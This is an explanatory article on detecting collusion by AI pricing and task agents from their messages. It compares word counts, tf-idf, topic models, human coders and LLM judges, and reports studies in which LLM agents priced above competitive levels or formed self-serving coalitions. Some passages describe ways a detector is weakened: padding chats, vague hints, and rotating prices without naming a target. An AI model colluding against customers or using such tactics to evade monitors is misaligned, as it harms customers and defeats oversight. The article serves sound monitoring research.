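# Detecting collusion from the wording of agents' messages: which signals are reliable and which are confounded

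## Collusion, innocent coordination and what a message can show

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of customers, other agents or the task their owners set them. In price-fixing, the familiar case, rival sellers agree to charge customers more than competition would allow. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) cites a deal in which representatives of Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples agreed to restrict the sale of alum, more than four centuries before the United States outlawed such agreements in the Sherman Act of 1890.

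People made those deals, and investigators looked for evidence of them in letters, minutes and testimony. Companies are now handing pricing to software, including language models, which are programs that read and write ordinary text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools of this kind. A language model that acts for its owner without step-by-step instructions is called an agent, and agents can write to one another. An overseer can search the record of their messages for signs of a deal, but honest businesses use much of the same vocabulary.

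In the first of two invented exchanges, two agents set prices for rival petrol stations on the same road. One writes, "Wholesale goes up on Monday. I will move to 1.80 a litre and hold there if you do the same." The other answers, "Agreed. 1.80 from Monday, no discounts." In the second, a fuel wholesaler's sales agent writes to the buying agent of a station it supplies, "Wholesale goes up on Monday. We will move to 1.80 a litre and hold there until the end of the month." The buying agent answers, "Agreed. 1.80 from Monday, no discounts."

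The first pair has fixed a price, while the second has settled what a delivery of fuel will cost. A program that counts words like "agreed" and "hold", or looks for a named price, will give both exchanges nearly the same score. The only telling difference in the wording is the clause "if you do the same", which makes one seller's price depend on a rival's. The other differences are outside the text: who competes with whom, whether the wholesale price really rose, and what each station charged from Monday on.

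Even that outside information can leave it unclear whether the two rival stations colluded. If the wholesale price did rise, they would probably have raised their prices with no message at all. Harrington makes this point about price data, also using petrol stations. Suppose one station raises its price and the other follows. The prices would look the same whether both stations faced the same increase in the cost of crude oil or the first rise was an invitation to collude and the second an acceptance.

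### What counts as collusion

In explicit collusion, the parties reach an agreement by communicating. In tacit collusion, each agent reacts to what the others do and, without any agreement, stops cutting prices after finding that a cut brings retaliation.

Harrington's definition covers both forms and is stricter than everyday usage. Under it, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a price above the competitive level and punish it for departing from that price. A simple example is a strategy that starts at a high price, stays there as long as everyone else has, and drops permanently to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. High prices alone do not qualify, since a government price floor produces them too. Fish and colleagues prefer a looser definition from Abada and colleagues, in which algorithmic collusion is any outcome above the competitive level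 that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to.

The looser definition is easier to apply because it requires only price data. Under the stricter one, messages are worth examining because if a punishment scheme works, nobody undercuts, so the punishment never happens and never appears in the price data. A threat in a message may be the only visible trace of the scheme.

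Innocent coordination is similar or jointly planned behaviour with a legitimate cause, such as a shared rise in costs or an assigned joint task. If one delivery agent tells another, "You take the north side, I'll take the south", they are sensibly dividing the work if they belong to the same company, but dividing the market if they belong to competing companies.

A marker is a feature of text, such as a named future price or a threat, that someone proposes as a sign of collusion. A confounder changes the wording, and sometimes the outcome too, so that a marker appears to show collusion when it does not. In the petrol example, the rise in costs leads agents both to write about higher prices and to charge them. Instructions can also affect both. Fish and colleagues ran their agents under two slightly different sets of instructions and found that one set produced both more talk of avoiding price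 wars and higher prices. They could not tell from this correlation whether the talk affected prices. They could claim that it did only after they reset the simulation, replaced an agent's written plans with sentences about avoiding price wars, and saw its prices rise.

### Two reference prices and an index

We can call a price too high only if we know what it would have been otherwise. Economists use two reference points. At the competitive price, or Nash price, no seller can gain by changing only its own price. This price can be well above cost. The joint-profit price maximises the sellers' combined profit and is what a single owner of all the firms would charge.

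In Harrington's smallest example, two sellers each choose between a low and a high price. The first number in each cell is seller A's profit, and the second is seller B's.

| | B charges low | B charges high |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges low** | 2, 2 | 6, 1 |
| **A charges high** | 1, 6 | 4, 4 |

The low price is the competitive one, because when both sellers charge it, a seller that switches to the high price alone cuts its profit from 2 to 1. The high price maximizes joint profit, at 8, but it is unstable because either seller can raise its own profit from 4 to 6 by undercutting the other.

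A threat deters undercutting if the punishment would lose the seller more than undercutting gains it. Undercutting gains a seller 2 once. If the rival then charges the low price for ever, the undercutter loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on profit one round ahead, relative to profit now. The later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 2 whenever δ is above one half, so a seller that cares even moderately about the future will keep charging the high price. A single round of punishment would not deter it, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

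The collusion index places observed profit between the two reference points:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where π̄ is average profit per seller and round, πᴺ is profit per seller at the competitive price, and πᴹ is profit per seller at the joint-profit price. Zero means competition and one means full collusion. Below zero, the sellers earn less than they would under ordinary competition.

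Suppose the two sellers meet ten times. In six rounds both charge the high price and earn 4 each. In one round A undercuts and earns 6 while the other seller earns 1, for an average of 3.5. In the last three rounds both charge the low price and earn 2 each. Average profit is (6 × 4 + 3.5 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 3.35, and the index is (3.35 − 2) / (4 − 2), or about 0.68. The undercutting round alone scores 0.75, even though one seller cheated the other. The index measures the sellers' combined profit, so it can't show whether either of them kept a bargain.

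The index's other weakness is its reference points. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine language models as sellers over 300 rounds in a simulated market with a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of about 1.47 and a joint-profit price of about 1.92. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.98 on the index, GPT-5 0.56, Mistral 7B 0.18 and Llama-3.1 8B −2.20. Under one set of instructions, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04, which should be impossible because a score of 1 is already the maximum joint profit. The paper lists profits of 0.183 and 0.316 per seller at the two reference prices, but the demand parameters in its main text imply about 0.223 and 0.337. If the scores were calculated from the listed profits, two sellers charging the competitive price would score about 0.3. After a correction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still be clearly collusive, but Mistral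 7B would not.

The index is nonetheless an outcome measure. It is computed from the agents' actions, not their messages, so it is useful for checking markers in the messages.

### Messages, reasoning traces and public statements

The text an overseer might read falls into three kinds, and they differ in who else can read it.

A message from one agent to another can itself create an agreement, because the recipient can act on it. For example, "Agreed. 1.80 from Monday" creates one between the rival stations.

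A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes for itself before it acts. The other agents do not see it, so an agent cannot use it to make or accept an offer. At most, it is evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Such evidence would be valuable. Harrington attributes much of the difficulty of cartel cases to the fact that nobody can observe managers' reasons for matching another firm's price, and a trace appears to show an agent's reasons. Whether the written reasons are the ones that determine the price is an empirical question. Fish and colleagues' agents also each keep a private file of "plans and insights", which the agent rewrites every round and receives back in the next, because the model has no memory between rounds.

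Press releases, interviews and executives' remarks to investors are public, so rivals can read them too. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They cited a remark by Richard Notebaert, chief executive of one of the companies, that competing in another's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this did not make it right. A remark like that could be a signal to rivals, or it could be an explanation of the company's strategy. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises companies to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

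A detector that reads only messages will find nothing in markets where agents don't exchange any. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, agents could influence each other only through the prices they set, yet pairs running on GPT-4 settled above the competitive price. The result held when the experimenters repeated the work with the much newer GPT-5.2.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law mostly does not forbid high prices, and in the United States it does not forbid tacit collusion either. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts have come to read this as requiring an agreement. Harrington describes a chain in which communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to high prices. Only the first link, the process by which firms reach their understanding, is illegal. He cites Judge Richard Posner's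 view that a firm may raise its price counting on its competitors to follow, as long as it does not communicate with them about it.

Judges have given a practical reason for drawing the line there. Stephen Breyer, as an appeals judge, called such pricing undesirable but asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Any seller that pays attention to its market would break such an order. Harrington adds that economists can rarely show with confidence from prices alone that firms are following a collusive strategy, and that a rule is a poor deterrent when convictions under it are unpredictable.

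In *Twombly*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to the start of a lawsuit. It held that parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough to survive a motion to dismiss, because firms that see the same market often act alike on their own. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

European law uses broader terms. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and it applies to conduct that has either the object or the effect of restricting competition. Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, cite European cases under which an agreement intended to fix prices is unlawful even if prices never moved.

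An illegal agreement and economic harm can each occur without the other. Two sellers who agree on a price and then both ignore the agreement may have broken the law without costing their customers anything. The agents in Fish and colleagues' market cost their customers a good deal of money but, on the usual reading of the Sherman Act, made no agreement. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, treats the second case as a gap in Article 101. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disputes that US law has the same gap, arguing that the assumptions behind the tolerance of tacit collusion among human managers do not apply to algorithms.

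Anyone building a detector should decide early whether it is meant to find agreements or harm. A detector trained on lawyers' judgments of transcripts will learn to find agreements, while one trained on prices will learn to find harm and may miss a flagrant conspiracy that failed.

### Two tests for a marker

Whichever target an overseer picks, a marker should pass two tests. It should predict behavior, so that agents act differently when it appears in their messages, above all in the prices they set. It should also distinguish collusion from innocent coordination by appearing only in collusion. The false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a marker flags, measures how badly it fails the second test.

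Predicting a price rise and distinguishing collusive agents from innocent ones are separate tests, and a marker can pass one and fail the other. "Wholesale goes up on Monday" strongly predicts a price rise, but it isn't a sign of collusion, because the price goes up in honest and rigged markets alike. A blunt proposal to fix a price helps identify a collusive agent, since innocent agents have little reason to write one, but it changes no price if the rival ignores it. Wording can still matter for prediction. Andres and Bruttel found that chat between two human sellers raised prices only when it was explicit about prices.

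Their market also shows why evidence on separation is much harder to find. Costs are zero and demand never changes, so no seller has an honest reason to tell the other that prices are going up. Lee and Park also hold costs fixed. A stable market is useful to experimenters because it makes the competitive price easy to compute. But a marker that does well in such a market has faced only the first test, because there is no innocent price talk that it could flag by mistake.

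## How messages are turned into scores

To test a marker, an overseer first has to turn text into numbers. They can count words from a list, use a program to group words that occur together, have people sort the messages by written rules, or have a language model rate them. These methods can give very different results for the same chat.

In an invented chat, two rival petrol stations both charge 1.70 a litre, the competitive price. Station A writes, "Let's both go to 1.80 on Monday." B answers, "No. I never agreed to hold 1.80 and I won't." A replies, "OK. If you stay at 1.70, so will I." A human reader will see that A offered to fix the price, B refused, and A went back to competing.

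### Word lists

Suppose the list contains "both", "hold", every form of "agree", and any price. A's offer scores 2, B's refusal scores 3, and A's last message scores 1, so the refusal ranks as the most suspicious message in the chat. Adding up the scores by station doesn't help, because A, which proposed the cartel, and B, which refused, both get 3.

The count ignores "never", "won't", and the "if" that makes A's last message conditional. It also ignores tense, so "we agreed last year" and "we will agree tomorrow" score the same. It misses messages that use words not on the list, so "Let's each add ten cents" scores zero even though it proposes the same price rise. A longer list would catch more of these phrasings but would also flag more innocent messages.

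Lee and Park classified each of their pricing agents' reasoning traces as competitive, cooperative or neutral by searching for indicator words. Their report that the open-source models never used cooperative language means that none of the cooperative indicator words appeared in those models' traces. In markets with three sellers, they also searched each trace for mentions of the other sellers, and counted a seller as paying attention to a rival if it mentioned that rival in at least about 5 of 300 rounds. A seller that mentions a rival in every round is therefore counted the same as one that does so in 2% of rounds.

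### Weighting and grouping words

Some methods don't require anyone to choose the words in advance. A common one is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a chat and the fewer other chats contain it:

$$w(t,d) = f(t,d)\,\ln\frac{N}{n(t)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times word t occurs in chat d, N is the number of chats, and n(t) is the number of chats that contain the word. The petrol chat contains "1.80" twice. If 5 chats out of 100 mention that price, its weight is 2 × ln 20, or about 6.0. If 80 chats mention it, its weight falls to 2 × ln 1.25, or about 0.45, and if all 100 do, it is zero. So tf-idf is a poor way to find words that colluding chats share if most of the chats come from cartels.

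A topic model groups words into topics. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each chat as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. A program first assigns every word to a topic at random. It then goes through the words repeatedly and reassigns each one, favoring topics that are already common in that chat and in which that word is already common, so words that often appear in the same chats end up in the same topic.

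For the petrol chat, the model might assign 60% to a topic whose top words are "1.80", "agree" and "Monday", and spread the rest over other topics. It would give the same figures if each station had sent the other's messages, or if someone shuffled all the words.

Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022), in *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, applied such a model to chats from 73 laboratory markets. Each market had three human sellers, a competitive price of 3 and a joint-profit price of 9. In 50 markets, a fourth participant played a competition authority that could fine the sellers. The researchers treated everything written in a market from round 2 to round 25 as one document. They corrected the spelling, removed very common words and reduced the rest to their stems. This left 19,888 words and numbers, 3,547 of them distinct.

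They also had to choose the number of topics. With too few, the model lumps unrelated subjects together, and with too many, topics become specific to a single group of sellers. They repeatedly fitted the model to 80% of the data and measured how well it predicted the other 20%. They stopped at 25 topics because adding more brought little improvement.

The topic model does not identify which topics are about collusion. Following their preregistered plan, Andres and colleagues counted a topic as explicit if "9" was among its ten most probable words. Two topics qualified. One also contained "okay", "yes", "12" and "7", which looks like bargaining over prices. The other contained "round", "25", "euro" and "hour". It may well be about the money to be made by charging 9 until the end, but the game had numbered rounds, so mentions of "round 9" also raise the count of 9s. A topic with the German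 word for "price agreement" among its top ten words did not qualify because "9" was not one of them.

Preparing the text can also change its meaning. In German, "wohl" means "probably" and "Wohl" means "welfare". The sellers used both, but they look the same in the prepared text. The researchers translated the word as "welfare" because that fitted a topic they named "Joint benefit", whose top words also include "higher", "same" and "shoes". The name would be harder to defend if the word were translated as "probably".

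The score has two further problems for an overseer. First, the model scores a market's whole chat at once, so it can't show whether talk about prices came before or after prices rose. The researchers say they could not get reliable estimates from it for single rounds. Second, the score is the share of the chat that is about prices, so sellers can lower it by adding other messages while keeping any agreement in place. One group decided to spam the authority and sent close to 60 messages in some rounds, many of them gibberish.

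### Finding the words that set two groups apart

Talk that hints at higher prices without naming one has no obvious "9" to search for. To find it, Andres and colleagues looked for words that were more prominent in the markets with fines, where sellers had a reason to be careful. They used a statistic called the relative rank differential. It starts by ranking the words in each group of chats by frequency, with the most frequent word at rank 1:

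$$D(w) = \frac{r_N(w) - r_S(w)}{r_S(w)}$$

Here r_S is the word's rank in markets with fines (sanctions) and r_N is its rank in markets without them. A word counts as typical of markets with fines if D is at least 1, meaning its rank number is at least twice as large in markets without them. If "higher" ranks 20th with fines and 60th without, D is (60 − 20)/20 = 2, and the word qualifies. If "okay" ranks 2nd with fines and 3rd without, D is 0.5, and it doesn't. Because D depends only on ranks, a word that ranks 1st with fines and 2nd without also qualifies, even if people used it almost equally often in both groups.

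The words "higher", "price" and "authority" stood out in the real chats. The researchers discarded "authority" because only the markets with fines had an authority. That confounder was easy to spot, but the formula picks up any difference between two groups of chats, whatever its cause. If an overseer compared suspected cartels in the fuel trade with honest firms in the furniture trade, the most distinctive words would be about fuel.

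### Human coders and agreement by chance

Human coders can follow who is speaking and what a "no" refers to, so they would not mistake B's refusal for an agreement. They need a codebook, a set of written rules for what to mark, and its wording affects what they mark. If the rule is to mark every message that proposes a price, a coder will mark A's first and last messages, but if the price has to be above the competitive level, the coder will mark only the first.

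Andres and colleagues gave rules of the second type to the participants who played the authority. Agreements on prices of 3 or less did not count. A roundabout description of a price counted as if the seller had written the number. A seller who wrote nothing could still be guilty if it charged the price that the other two had agreed on. Applying this last rule requires the sellers' prices as well as their messages.

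Coding is slow, and people make mistakes or read the rules differently, so researchers usually have two people code the same messages and report how often they agree. This figure is misleading when the marker is rare. Suppose two coders each flag 20 messages out of 1,000 and never flag the same one:

| | Coder 2 flags | Coder 2 does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1 flags** | 0 | 20 |
| **Coder 1 does not flag** | 20 | 960 |

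They agree on 960 messages, or 96%, although they disagree about every message that either of them thought was suspicious.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement we should expect if the coders flagged messages at random. If coder 1 flags a share *a* of the messages and coder 2 a share *b*, they would both flag a share *ab* by chance and both leave alone a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Chance agreement is therefore

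$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

With observed agreement p_o, the coders have beaten chance by p_o − p_e. The most they could have beaten it by is 1 − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608)/0.0392, or about −0.02, so the coders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. If they had flagged 10 messages in common, raw agreement would have risen only to 98%, but kappa would have risen to 0.49.

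Andres and colleagues had two coders mark each message as an explicit suggestion to collude, an indirect attempt, or neither. The coders agreed on 99.40% of messages for explicit suggestions and 99.57% for indirect attempts. The paper gives no kappa, but we can estimate it for explicit suggestions, which made up about 7% of messages on average across the 73 markets. If both coders flagged messages at that rate, kappa was about 0.95. Even at a rate of 2%, it would be about 0.85, so this coding was probably very consistent.

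Judging whether a cartel existed was harder. The participants who played the authority were trained, and were paid for matching the verdicts of an expert in competition law, but they agreed with him in only 76% of cases on whether a firm belonged to a cartel. If each side found a cartel in about half the cases, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.53. Agreement of 76% on a common label can be much better evidence of reliability than 96% on a rare one, because chance agreement is higher when a label is rare.

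The topic model can also be compared with human coding. In markets without fines, the model assigned 32% of the chat to the explicit topics, while the coders marked 15% of the messages as explicit. With fines, the figures were 9% and 4%. Both methods found more explicit talk in the markets without fines, but the model's figures were about twice the coders'. An alarm set at 20% would therefore flag the average market without fines if it used the topic model, but not if it used human coding.

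### Model judges

Like a human coder, a model judge can take account of negation, conditions and who is speaking, and it is much cheaper. It needs a transcript, a question and a scale. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to audit teams of language-model agents that share a task, such as dividing up software tickets. A few members of a team may work for themselves at the team's expense. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the conversation under three different prompts and gives a score from 0 to 5 and a written reason each time. The audit then averages the three scores.

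The "simple" prompt asks, "Did collusion occur on this blackboard between agents?" A blackboard is a shared message channel. The "medium" prompt asks whether agents tried to tamper with the decisions of agents in other channels. The "complex" prompt asks whether they tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate agents on other blackboards.

These are different questions, so the average can be low even when one score is high. In the petrol chat, nobody tries to influence a third party, so a judge that follows the instructions should give 0 on the last two prompts. Even if B had accepted the offer enthusiastically and the judge had given a 5 on the first prompt, the average would be only 1.7. The prompts suit a coalition inside a larger team, but the average would be far too low for an ordinary price-fixing deal between two firms.

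The scale also affects the score. On the simple prompt, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an honest team can score well above zero just by planning its work. A 4 means strong collusion, and the prompt lists secrecy as one of the signs. If the judge's input shows that a conversation took place on a private channel, the judge may therefore give it a higher score whatever the agents wrote. The choice of model also matters. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, the scores fell and collusion in the conversations became less visible.

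To check the judge, three people rated 36 transcripts on all three prompts without knowing which experimental condition each came from. Agreement among the people was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and an ordered scale. The judge's agreement with people was measured with Kendall's tau-b, which compares how two raters order pairs of transcripts. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. Each person was also left out in turn, and that person and the judge were each compared with the other two people.

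| Prompt | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge and median human (tau-b) | Judge and two people (tau-b) | Third person and the same two (tau-b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.756 | 0.669 | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Medium | 0.639 | 0.371 | 0.424 | 0.662 |
| Complex | 0.513 | 0.416 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

If there were no ties, a tau-b of 0.669 would mean that the judge and the human median ordered about five pairs in six the same way, and 0.371 would mean about two in three. The people also agreed less with each other as the questions moved from collusion in general to manipulation, so part of the difficulty comes from the questions.

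Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as another person did, because the confidence intervals for the difference included zero on all three prompts. But with only 36 transcripts, those intervals are bound to be wide, and on the medium prompt the judge scored much lower than the third person (0.424 against 0.662). I would trust the judge on the simple prompt and be wary of it on the other two.

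The check was also easier than real monitoring would be. The researchers chose equal numbers of transcripts that the judge had already scored low, medium and high, and such a spread is easier to rank than a stream of mostly harmless conversations. Tau-b also compares only the order of the scores. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would get the same tau-b but would set off many more alarms at a fixed threshold.

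A language model can also pull particular statements out of a text instead of rating the whole. Lee and Park had Qwen-2.5 32B, an open-source model, list every causal claim in a reasoning trace, such as a claim that a lower price would raise demand. They then checked its output on 40 traces. It had found 119 claims correctly, reported 18 that were wrong and missed 9. Its precision, the share of reported claims that were right, was 119/137, or 0.87. Its recall, the share of real claims that it found, was 119/128, or 0.93. The F1 score combines the two:

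$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.90$$

F1 doesn't count text that everyone correctly leaves unflagged, so it isn't inflated when a marker is rare, as raw agreement is. The two coders who never flagged the same message would have an F1 of zero.

The figure of 0.90 is good, but it measures how well the extractor finds causal claims, not how well it finds collusion. The test also has weaknesses. Lee and Park did the checking themselves with the extractor's answers in front of them, which makes it easy to overlook claims it missed. Half of the traces came from Qwen-2.5 32B itself, and recall was 0.99 on those but 0.86 on traces from GPT-5.

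In 13 of the 18 false claims, the extractor got the cause wrong. For example, it attributed an effect to the competitor's price when the trace attributed it to the agent's own price. This error is a problem for detecting collusion because "if I cut my price, demand will rise" is ordinary business reasoning, while a claim about the effect of a rival's price may be part of a scheme to match it.

### Labels that already depend on the chat

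All these checks compare one reading of a text with another. To test whether a marker predicts collusion, we need to know which markets were collusive. If the person who decided that had read the chat, any correlation between the marker and their judgment comes partly from both being based on the same messages.

Suppose there are 100 markets, and in 50 of them the sellers name a price in their chat. Suppose this talk has no effect, and prices end up high in half of the markets with it and half of those without. If a judge declares a cartel wherever the sellers named a price and prices were high, the judge will find 25 cartels among the 50 markets with price talk and none among the other 50. Naming a price will then look like a strong predictor of cartels, even though it had no effect on prices.

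The expert in the study by Andres and colleagues worked similarly. He received the complete chats and prices, and under rules he helped develop, neither high prices without an agreement nor an agreement that nobody kept counted as a cartel. The researchers recognise that this ties his verdicts to the wording of the chats, and they treat the average price as the better measure. Among the markets with fines, those with more explicit talk scored 0.44 on the expert's scale of cartel activity, against 0.23 for the rest (p = 0.008). Their average price was also higher, at 7.01 against 6.27 (p = 0.05), and only this price difference is independent evidence that the talk mattered.

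Andres and Bruttel also had participants and a legal expert judge cartels from both chat and prices. In some of their markets, however, two sellers counted as a cartel for the purpose of fines as soon as both had agreed to open the chat. That label isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on what anyone wrote, but it would count two sellers as a cartel even if they never discussed colluding.

Choosing words and testing them on the same chats creates a similar problem. Andres and colleagues picked "higher" and "price" because those words were more prominent in markets with fines, used them to select three topics of indirect talk, and then found that all three topics were more common in markets with fines. The selection made that result likely. Human coders provided a separate check, marking 9% of messages as indirect attempts in markets with fines and 1% in the others. Without human coders,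 a researcher could choose the words using half of the markets and test them on the other half.

A model judge's score is a poor label for testing a word list, because a list that predicts the score may only be reproducing the judge's ratings rather than detecting collusion. Outcome measures such as price and profit avoid this problem because they don't come from the judge.

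## Naming a price and talking vaguely about higher prices

A named price is the most obvious marker, since sellers who want to charge the same price have to settle on one. But sellers also mention prices when they report what they charged last week or complain about what a rival is charging. An overseer therefore has to check whether the price is past or future, whose price it is, how exact it is, whether it depends on what the rival does, and how the rival responds.

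### What turns a price into a proposal

In these invented messages, one petrol station writes to a rival while the competitive price is 1.70 a litre.

| Message | Time | Whose price | Exact? | Depends on the rival? | Proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We both charged 1.80 last week." | Past | Both | Yes | No | No |
| "I'm going to 1.80 on Monday." | Future | Own | Yes | No | Unclear |
| "I'll go to 1.80 on Monday if you do." | Future | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
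| "Let's both go to 1.80 on Monday." | Future | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Let's both add ten cents on Monday." | Future | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We should all be charging more." | Future | Both | No | No | No |

A proposal asks the rival to do something about a future price, and is exact enough for both sides to check later whether the rival did it. A collusive proposal also seeks a price above the competitive level. It doesn't have to state the price, because "add ten cents" is just as easy to check as "1.80". The second message is unclear because it asks for nothing, but the rival may still read it as an invitation, especially if the station had no other reason to send it.

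Messages in real chats are shorter. In one of the laboratory markets run by Andres and colleagues, a seller opened with "All 9", which proposed that every seller charge 9. Two rounds later, the same seller suggested that they all go "a little higher". This second message also proposed a joint future price, but it didn't specify the number.

The rival's response matters as much as the proposal. Suppose an agent proposes that both raise their price from 1.70 to 1.80 on Monday. If the rival writes "Agreed", the two have a deal. If it writes nothing but charges 1.80 on Monday, a competition authority may still treat it as a party to the deal. If it writes nothing and stays at 1.70, the proposal has failed, so the proposal's wording alone is not enough to predict a high price.

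The two main experiments in this section, both run by economists in Potsdam, compare whole chats that are more or less explicit about prices. An explicit chat usually contains a future price, a joint plan and some form of assent, and nobody has yet measured what each of these contributes on its own.

### Three sellers, with and without fines

People generally collude more easily when they can talk. Fonseca and Normann, in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, compared laboratory markets with and without communication. Talking raised profits whatever the number of sellers, and raised them most in medium-sized markets. Knowing that sellers can talk is therefore informative about collusion, but it doesn't show which words matter.

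Andres and colleagues examined the wording of sellers' messages in their three-seller experiment, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2023. Before each round after the first, the sellers had 60 seconds to write whatever they liked. In 23 markets, they could do so without risking a fine. In the 50 markets with fines, an investigation had a 10% chance of starting at random in each round, and also started whenever a seller reported its own group.

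Each seller earned 100 points a round if all three charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if all three charged 9. A seller that dropped to 5 while the others stayed at 9 earned 322 that round and left the others with 20 each. If the others then charge 3 for ever, undercutting is unprofitable when a seller's weight on the next round, relative to the current one, is above (322 − 180)/(322 − 100), or about 0.64. The game continued after round 25 with a probability of two thirds, just above this threshold. Fines raise the threshold to 0.68, and to 0.88 in the markets where the first seller to report escaped its fine. Fines therefore make a deal harder to sustain regardless of what the sellers write.

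| Rounds 2 to 25 | No fines (23 markets) | Fines (50 markets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 8.84 | 6.64 |
| Cartel activity, as judged by the legal expert | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Share of chat that is explicit about prices | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Share of chat that hints at higher prices | 0.04 | 0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The price gap opened as soon as the sellers could talk. In round 1, before any chat, prices averaged 6.29 in markets without fines and 6.03 in markets with fines. In round 2, they rose to 8.46 in markets without fines and stayed at 6.03 in markets with fines.

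Fines confound the relationship between explicit talk and high prices when all 73 markets are pooled. They gave sellers a reason to word their messages carefully, and they also changed prices through the incentives just described. The markets with the most explicit talk therefore also had the highest prices, and explicit talk would look like an excellent marker to an overseer who pooled the data, even if the wording had no effect on prices.

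A fairer comparison uses only the 50 markets that faced fines. Among these, the half with more explicit talk charged 0.74 more on average, about a third of the gap between markets with and without fines. But part of that difference could exist because high prices led to explicit talk. Both averages cover the same 24 rounds, and sellers already charging 9 have good reason to keep writing "stay at 9".

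### How much of the effect of fines came through the wording

Andres and colleagues also tried to split the effect of fines into a part that worked through explicit talk and a part that did not. The technique is called mediation analysis. In its simplest, linear form it uses two equations, where T is 1 in a market with fines and 0 otherwise, E is the explicit share of the chat, and P is the average price:

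$$E = a_0 + aT \qquad\qquad P = b_0 + cT + bE$$

Fines change explicit talk by *a*, and each unit of explicit talk changes the price by *b*, so fines change the price by *ab* through explicit talk. The rest of their effect on the price, *c*, is direct.

Andres and colleagues estimated that fines lowered the price by 2.2 points. The direct effect was 1.82 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.44). Wording accounted for 0.39 points, or about 18% of the total, but this estimate was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09), and its interval ran from a fall of 0.91 to a rise of 0.05. Fines cut the explicit share by 0.23, so in the linear version, an extra 10 percentage points of explicit talk would correspond to a price about 0.17 points higher, on a scale where collusion is worth 6 points.

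The researchers regard 18% as a lower bound because explicit talk and prices didn't both vary much in either group of markets. Without fines, the amount of explicit talk varied widely, but nearly every market charged about 9. With fines, prices varied widely, but there was little explicit talk in any market.

That is a good reason to call the estimate imprecise, but not to call it a lower bound. The method also assumes that, among markets with the same treatment, nothing else affects both the wording and the price. Trusting sellers may well write more openly and also charge more, in which case the method would attribute the effect of trust to the wording. The share of talk that is explicit is also an odd measure of dose, because three sellers who agree on a price of 9 in one exchange and then chat about football would have a low explicit share even though their cartel works.

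### The researchers knew which number to look for

Andres and colleagues designed the market and knew its joint-profit price, so they could choose 9 as their marker before collecting any data. The sellers also knew this price, because each had a table of profits. Without fines, "9" was the second most common word or number in the chats, after "yes", but with fines it wasn't among the ten most common.

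An overseer of real sellers doesn't know the price that would maximize their joint profit. That price depends on costs and demand, which outsiders can only estimate, and it changes when either does. The overseer could instead flag every number that looks like a price, but this would also flag remarks about old prices and competitive prices.

Even in the laboratory, searching messages for the price 9 could have missed the most profitable scheme. If all three sellers charge 9, they earn 180 each. If two charge 7 and the third charges 12, the third sells nothing, but the average profit across all three is about 218. By taking turns at 12, all three can earn more than they would at 9, without ever mentioning 9. The topic model counted talk of 7 and 12 as explicit only because 9 was in the same topic.

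A rule that works without a known target would have to look for proposals that give a rival a future price to match. The human coders came closer to this by marking any explicit suggestion to collude.

### Vague talk about higher prices

Sellers who faced fines still talked about prices, but less directly. Andres and colleagues found three kinds of vague talk: excuses for high prices (with words like "product", "quality" and "customer"), unspecific appeals to raise prices, and remarks about the joint benefit.

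In one market with fines, a seller asked whether the profit wasn't too small for both of them, and another answered "higher!" Soon afterwards they tried to work out who had started an investigation, and one wrote, "No further agreements ;)".

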